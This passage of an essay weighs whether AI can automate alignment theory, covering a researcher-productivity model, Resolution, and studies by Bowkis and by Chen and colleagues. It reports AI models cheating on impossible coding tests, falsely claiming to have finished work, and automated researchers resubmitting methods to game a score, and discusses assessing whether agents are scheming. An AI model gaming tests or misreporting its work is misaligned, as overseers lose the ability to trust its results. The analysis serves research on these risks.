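In the numerical model of a research field, 20 researchers with 60 ready problems produced 10 results a year, because each problem took one person two years. Suppose machines can solve any ready problem with almost no time or effort, but a researcher needs six months to check each answer. Checking includes understanding the proof, making sure the machine solved the intended problem, and working out what the result means for safety. The 20 researchers can then check 40 answers a year, so the 60 problems last a year and a half instead of six years.

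After that, output depends on how fast people pose new problems. The table assumes that posing one takes a researcher a year and that every researcher can do every task.

| Who does what | Researcher-years per result | Results a year from 20 researchers | Gain from one more researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pose and solve | 3 | 6.7 | 0.33 |
| People pose and check, machines solve | 1.5 | 13.3 | 0.67 |
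| The same, but a check takes one month | 1.08 | 18.5 | 0.92 |
| Machines pose and solve, people check for six months | 0.5 | 40 | 2 |

As machines take over more of the work, each remaining researcher becomes more productive, so adding another is worth more. Automated solvers could therefore make a shortage of researchers more harmful instead of ending it. But the added researcher must be able to do the tasks still left to people. If only five of the 20 researchers can pose problems, the field gets five new problems a year and, once the first 60 are solved, five results a year, with or without the machines.

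The assumption that machines can solve any ready problem is also generous. If they could solve only one in ten, they would finish six of the 60 and leave 54, which is still more than five years' work for 20 researchers.

### What AI systems have proved

When Resolution launched in June 2026, it cited a recent result on the Erdős unit distance conjecture as a sign that AI systems can now do mathematical research. Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than $n$. Frontier AI models disproved the conjecture.

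That result doesn't show what share of a list of open problems an AI system would solve. According to Resolution, the recent successes on Erdős's problems came from automation that people developed interactively and then ran on a large set of well-defined problems. One success from a large set could come alongside many failures.

AI systems also produce convincing but false proofs, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which language models did so. A proof checker such as Lean will catch these if the problem is formal. If it isn't, a person has to find the mistake, which takes some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

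Some people already use AI systems for theoretical work related to alignment. *The Alignment Trap* (2025), a preprint about impossibility results in alignment, acknowledges language models' help in developing its formal proofs. The acknowledgement doesn't specify which steps the models supplied, so this is weak evidence. Wiblin, summarising a podcast interview with the philosopher William MacAskill, reports that ChatGPT Pro let MacAskill formalise parts of a theory that were beyond his mathematical training. His subject was analytic philosophy, but the same help could let people with good ideas and little mathematics contribute to alignment theory. They would need somebody else to check the mathematics, so the number of people who can pose problems might grow faster than the number who can check the answers.

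Few published alignment problems are ready for a theorem prover. Of the 34 subproblems on UK AISI's page about complexity theory, only three are stated formally. Someone would have to choose definitions for each of the other 31 before AI systems could begin a proof.

For some problems, learning only whether a conjecture is true is also not very useful. A proof of Christiano and colleagues' conjecture 5.4 is much more useful if it rests on a natural class of functions than on a contrived one, but rewarding an AI system only for correct proofs does not steer it toward the more useful kind.

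### Irving's case for automating theory

Geoffrey Irving gave the optimistic view on 29 June 2026 in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit with a podcast. By then he had left UK AISI and become chief scientist of Resolution, which he co-founded.

Irving said that AI companies do hardly any theory because experiments have worked so well that their researchers find it hard to try anything else. But experiments on current models may be a poor guide to models more capable than people. For example, today's models can argue for only a few turns before their accuracy decays, but Irving expects a superintelligent system not to have this problem. Nobody can run that longer debate yet, but a theorist can model it mathematically and ask whether honesty is a winning strategy.

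Irving also thinks theory may be easier to automate than experimental work. AI systems improve fastest at tasks where a machine can verify success, and proving theorems is one of them. Someone usually has to judge what the result of an experiment means.

People would work mainly on definitions, proposing ways to model the alignment problem, while AI systems generated conjectures, tried to prove them, looked for counterexamples and ran numerical experiments. Irving said that one trait of a world-class theorist is "definitional creativity", and he hopes that mathematicians, computer scientists and physicists can bring it to alignment from their own fields.

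Irving would like to see a toy model of how AI systems are trained. Companies train a system on human text, ask it in perhaps thousands of different ways to produce new data, train on that data, and repeat. He wonders whether a toy model with only two parts, the initial training and the training on self-generated data, would reproduce some strange effects that experimenters have found. In one, called emergent misalignment, a language model trained to write insecure code also starts to express admiration for dictators. In another, called subliminal learning, a language model with a preference for owls writes lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers picks up the same preference. If the toy model showed both effects, theorists could use it to study which training methods preserve good traits. At present this is a research direction, and most of the work would be in choosing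 what to leave out of the toy model.

Irving's optimism depends on the mathematics being shallow. He thinks researchers might need only six months or a year to find a good model of algorithms that combine speed with a large stock of rules of thumb. He said it would be "very rough" if the field needed decades of deep theory, because his best guess is that superintelligence will arrive in two or three years, though it might take ten. The evidence that the definitions are shallow is mostly that few people have looked for them. Altair, by contrast, expected a definition of optimisation to take years. Irving also said that obfuscated arguments still have no good solution, although he helped to design the protocol that partly deals with them.

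### Resolution

Resolution was originally called Sequent. Geoffrey Irving and his colleagues renamed it two weeks after the launch because a new formal verification company already had that name (*Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*).

Irving told 80,000 Hours that his old team, UK AISI's alignment team, had bet on field-building, and that Resolution was relying more on machines. The old team had wanted about ten times as many theorists, whereas Resolution wants a few dozen staff with very large computing budgets. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, which carried Resolution's advertisement for a chief operating officer, it had nearly 30 staff after a couple of months, including those who joined through its merger with Timaeus.

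Resolution's planned research areas include scalable oversight, learning theory, heuristic arguments, game theory and the study of personas (bundles of related traits that a model picks up in training). Each research director will have substantial control over hiring and direction. Resolution expects the areas to supply each other with problems. Work on heuristic arguments, for example, has produced conjectures that complexity theorists might settle. Such exchanges could ease a shortage of ready problems without requiring new research agendas.

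Theory also gives Resolution a second way to reject bad ideas. Suppose AI systems propose 100 ideas, ten of them good, and an experiment passes nine of the good ones and 18 of the bad. Only a third of the ideas that pass are good. If a theoretical test is just as accurate and makes different mistakes, about eight good ideas and four bad ones pass both tests, which raises the good share to roughly two-thirds. The second test helps much less if the theory and the experiment share a mistaken assumption.

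According to Resolution, proofs will probably not be enough on their own. Its theorems will be about simplified models, so an experiment could still add confidence after a machine had checked the proof. It also says that automation may not work in time. It suggests that the hardest part of mathematics is choosing good definitions, and that AI systems do not yet have the judgement of the best human researchers.

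Some of Resolution's staff are uncomfortable with its emphasis on automation. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, a group that has since joined expressed concern that research on automation could shorten the time left. The author expected Resolution to avoid work that might improve general-purpose AI, but said that joining did not mean endorsing everything the organisation did.

### How automated research could mislead

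Irving also helped to write the most detailed argument against relying on automation. Bowkis and colleagues, all at UK AISI at the time, examined a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the research needed to show that the next is safe. They claim that people could still confidently deploy a dangerous system, even if the agents find what looks like a solution and do not deliberately sabotage the research.

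The plan has to produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own). Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, which don't. Proving a theorem is a crisp task. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. Others are hard to supervise because human judgement about them is systematically wrong, and the safety assessment depends on several of these.

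One such task is measurement. Researchers can't put a possibly dangerous system in a position to cause a catastrophe and watch what it does. They have to study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how relevant the results are.

Combining evidence from several papers is also difficult, because every paper could be correct and the overall assessment still far too confident. Suppose a reader initially thinks an agent is as likely to be scheming as not. Ten papers then report favourable results, each three times as likely if the agent is safe as if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about one in 59,000. But suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption, in which case a schemer would have produced exactly the same results as a safe agent. The chance of scheming is then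 about 9 per cent, and more papers of the same kind would hardly reduce it.

Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues think those of AI systems will be harder to find:

- Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.
- An AI system may make mistakes that no person would, so reviewers don't know to look for them.
- Agents with the same training tend to go wrong in the same way.
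- They can also produce more research than people can review, and may use arguments that people can't follow.

Current models already give some cause for concern. Bowkis and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time when given impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples.

In most sciences, later work exposes earlier mistakes, as when experiments and a better theory led physicists to give up the aether, the medium in which light was supposed to travel. But an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead to a catastrophe before anyone found the error, so the agents would have to get the fuzzy tasks right the first time. They could train on easier tasks and carry the skill over to hard ones, but confirming that they had done so would require being able to judge the hard tasks. Scalable oversight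 could instead break a hard judgement into easier ones, but existing methods have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that depend on one another.

Irving can hold both positions because they concern different parts of the work. A machine can check whether a theorem about debate follows from its assumptions, but not whether the assumptions describe a real AI system, whether this was the right theorem to prove, or how much the result should reassure us. Bowkis and colleagues count steering a body of research, which includes choosing problems, among the tasks that are hard to supervise. Their argument is compatible with AI solving problems, but it implies that the people who pose the problems and interpret the answers become more important.

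It also explains why Irving expects capabilities research to gain more from automation than alignment research does. In the interview, he imagined that developers of superintelligent systems made a mistake 20 per cent of the time in each kind of work. A capabilities mistake produces a weak model, which the developers eventually notice and fix, but an alignment mistake may produce a model that takes over the world, and then they can't try again.

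### Institutions as the bottleneck

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, gives a different reason for doubt. It addresses what it calls the "big" version of the plan to automate alignment, in which alignment research is limited by how capable AI systems are. Better systems would then speed up alignment research while also creating greater risks. Some researchers and forecasters have inferred that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of six to 12 months.

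Contrary to the starting assumption, the paper argues that useful progress depends on building institutional capacity, and that structural barriers, rather than a lack of intelligence, are the main obstacle to automated alignment research. If so, a more intelligent AI system would not bring the expected burst of progress, and anyone counting on the critical period would enter it unprepared.

The Alignment Project took about seven months to announce its grants, which is more than half of even the longer critical period, and most of the research could not begin until then. AI systems that prove theorems could not have shortened that wait. Access to models is another barrier. Resolution warns that AI companies may refuse to share their most advanced models with independent groups that lack strong security, and that in some cases the companies may not be free to share them at all. A mathematician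 with an excellent definition and an ordinary university computer might then have to work with weaker solvers than the companies use.

Institutions would also have to provide people who can judge the output. In the late stage of automation that Bowkis and colleagues describe, human researchers resemble a funding body that evaluates the results of its grants. Funders already have too few people who can assess theoretical work written by humans.

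Some institutions can be set up quickly if there is money. Resolution had funding, offices and staff within months, but that was partly because it absorbed an existing group and hired from a government team, and other new organisations can't all do the same.

### Ten failures with a score

An Anthropic experiment from August 2026 is more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten known failures to reduce, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs) and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

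For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a way to train a small open model, and had about 30 minutes of training on one processor to try it. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark, it calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

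$$\text{fraction closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A model that improves from 60 to 80 per cent on a benchmark has closed half the gap to 100 per cent. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these fractions across three benchmarks, so a method that closed none of the gap on one benchmark would score zero overall. They never saw the test questions, and a fourth benchmark was hidden from them.

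On all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods Chen and colleagues chose for further tests worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each developing a method. The participants' ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents found a better method for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, and because the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to their results.

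In that last finding, the agents needed no human help with how to reach their targets, but people had already set those targets by building the benchmarks that defined each failure. The finding therefore does not show that human guidance is worthless. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar division of labour, in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods.

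### Why theory may be different

Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith argues that experimental alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating, but that some other alignment research may be especially hard to evaluate.

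Within theory, the result is most likely to carry over to formal conjectures, since Lean checks proofs more reliably than any benchmark measures success. Even there, the agents would lose the advantage of getting a score after every half-hour experiment, which let them improve their methods gradually. A failed proof usually gets no score that shows how close it came.

Definitions are harder to score than proofs. One could test them against cases like those Altair collected for optimisation, but an AI system could pass with a definition that just lists the cases, much as a model can overfit a benchmark. People would have to add new cases and decide whether a definition that passed them captured anything useful.

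The agents also tended to settle on familiar approaches. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which built on published work. This did no visible harm on measured failures, because the breadth of the ideas did not correlate with the score. It could matter a great deal in theoretical work, where Irving's hope of a transforming idea depends on trying approaches that differ from one another. A thousand agents that all begin from the same literature may try only a few different approaches.

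Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Chance can't get a wrong proof past a proof checker, but an agent free to choose its own definitions could choose ones that made the theorem easy, and the checker would accept the proof.

### Whether AI systems could pose the problems too

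People might remain the scarce input only until AI systems learn to pose good problems. Interviewers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) asked researchers what stood in the way of autonomous AI research. Many thought AI systems lacked creativity, but two said that a system can easily produce many ideas and that the challenge is telling good ones from bad. Another said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously. On this view, if an AI system wrote a thousand alignment problems, human theorists would still have to assess them.

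Irving thinks that AI systems' skill at fuzzy tasks lags behind their skill at verifiable ones, but not by years. If he is right, there may be only a short period in which machines can solve problems but not choose them. Resolution says that researchers now acquire their judgement through long experience and intensive mentorship. Newcomers get much of that experience by solving problems that somebody else has prepared, like the summer projects that Kosoy offered, and machines would solve those problems first. A supervisor could still assign them as exercises, but a student might struggle to publish or get a grant for a proof that a machine could produce overnight.

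The value of training a theorist now therefore depends heavily on when superintelligence arrives. A student who needs four years to learn to pose good problems would finish after it arrives if Irving's best guess is right, but would have decades of useful work ahead if Kosoy's is.
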